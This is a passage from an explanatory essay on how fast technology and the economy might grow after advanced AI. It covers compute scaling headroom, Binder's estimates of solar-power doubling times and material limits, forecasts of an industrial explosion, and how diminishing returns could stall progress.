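At today's rates of progress, using up the room for growth would take decades. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, they would use up 11 orders of magnitude in about 23 years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, through both better chips and more of them. At that rate, covering the 11 orders of magnitude that Forethought estimates for hardware on Earth would take about 28 years.

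Forecasts of much faster change usually assume that AI will speed up all three loops. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho object that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after a large population of superhuman AI agents gets to work. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it had automated AI research, but they rarely see anyone try to work out whether enough excellent workers could then build a Dyson sphere in a few years.

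They suggest picking one technology, stating what the AI workers can do, and estimating how long they would take to build it. Modelling a superintelligence is hard, but if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. As precedents they cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, and Arthur C. Clarke, who foresaw communications satellites about 19 years early. They admit that they chose successful predictions. Tsiolkovsky's case also illustrates their complaint, because the first rocket reached space 41 years later and his calculation could not have predicted that date.

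The only public example they could think of is Binder's work on solar power. Binder asks how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build a second one. The design is flimsy on purpose: thin panels that last one year instead of 25, with batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. Building it takes about 900,000 joules for each watt it supplies. A watt is a joule per second, so the system pays back its energy in

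900,000 seconds ≈ 10.4 days.

Today's solar panels take about a year. Building the factories also takes energy, and materials take time to process, so Binder's shortest doubling time for this design is 16 days. The shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across four designs, with delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain.

Starting from today's total energy supply, a 16-day doubling time, taken literally, would cover all the land on Earth with panels in four and a half months, but materials would run short first. Binder calculates that known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 trillion watts, about five times current energy use, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs could avoid caesium. By the same figures, known copper resources are less than a third of what full coverage would take, although Binder expects copper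 to run short only when panels cover most of the land.

Parts of the economy other than energy also limit how fast it can grow. Using American industrial data, Binder estimates that if robots did all the work with today's production methods, the economy could double in about seven months at best. Free energy would shorten that only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then be the constraint. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could limit a more advanced economy more than energy does, but finds them harder to analyse from first principles. Chips matter most for AI, and their production is the least analysed part of the production loop.

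Damon Binder of AI Frontiers gives a more cautious figure, with output doubling roughly every year without new breakthroughs. All of these rates assume that somebody wants to build as fast as possible. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a commenter makes the fair point that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will start growing later than software and grow more slowly, with people doing the manual work under AI direction until robots can replace them.

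### Stopping short of the limits

Forethought's note leaves out human constraints and says that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does. The effect of diminishing returns depends on how fast research gets harder. If each order of magnitude took twice as much research as the one before, the eleventh would take about 1,000 times as much as the first, which a large population of AI researchers might manage. If each took ten times as much, the eleventh would take 10 billion times as much. Nobody has measured which is closer for software, and a shortage of compute for experiments would slow progress further in either case.

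Older industries show that a technology can stall near its physical limit or far from it. Binder reports that the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and that this ratio has barely changed in decades. Getting closer takes extra equipment that costs more than the energy it would save. Titanium producers are much further from the minimum, but they still use the same energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.
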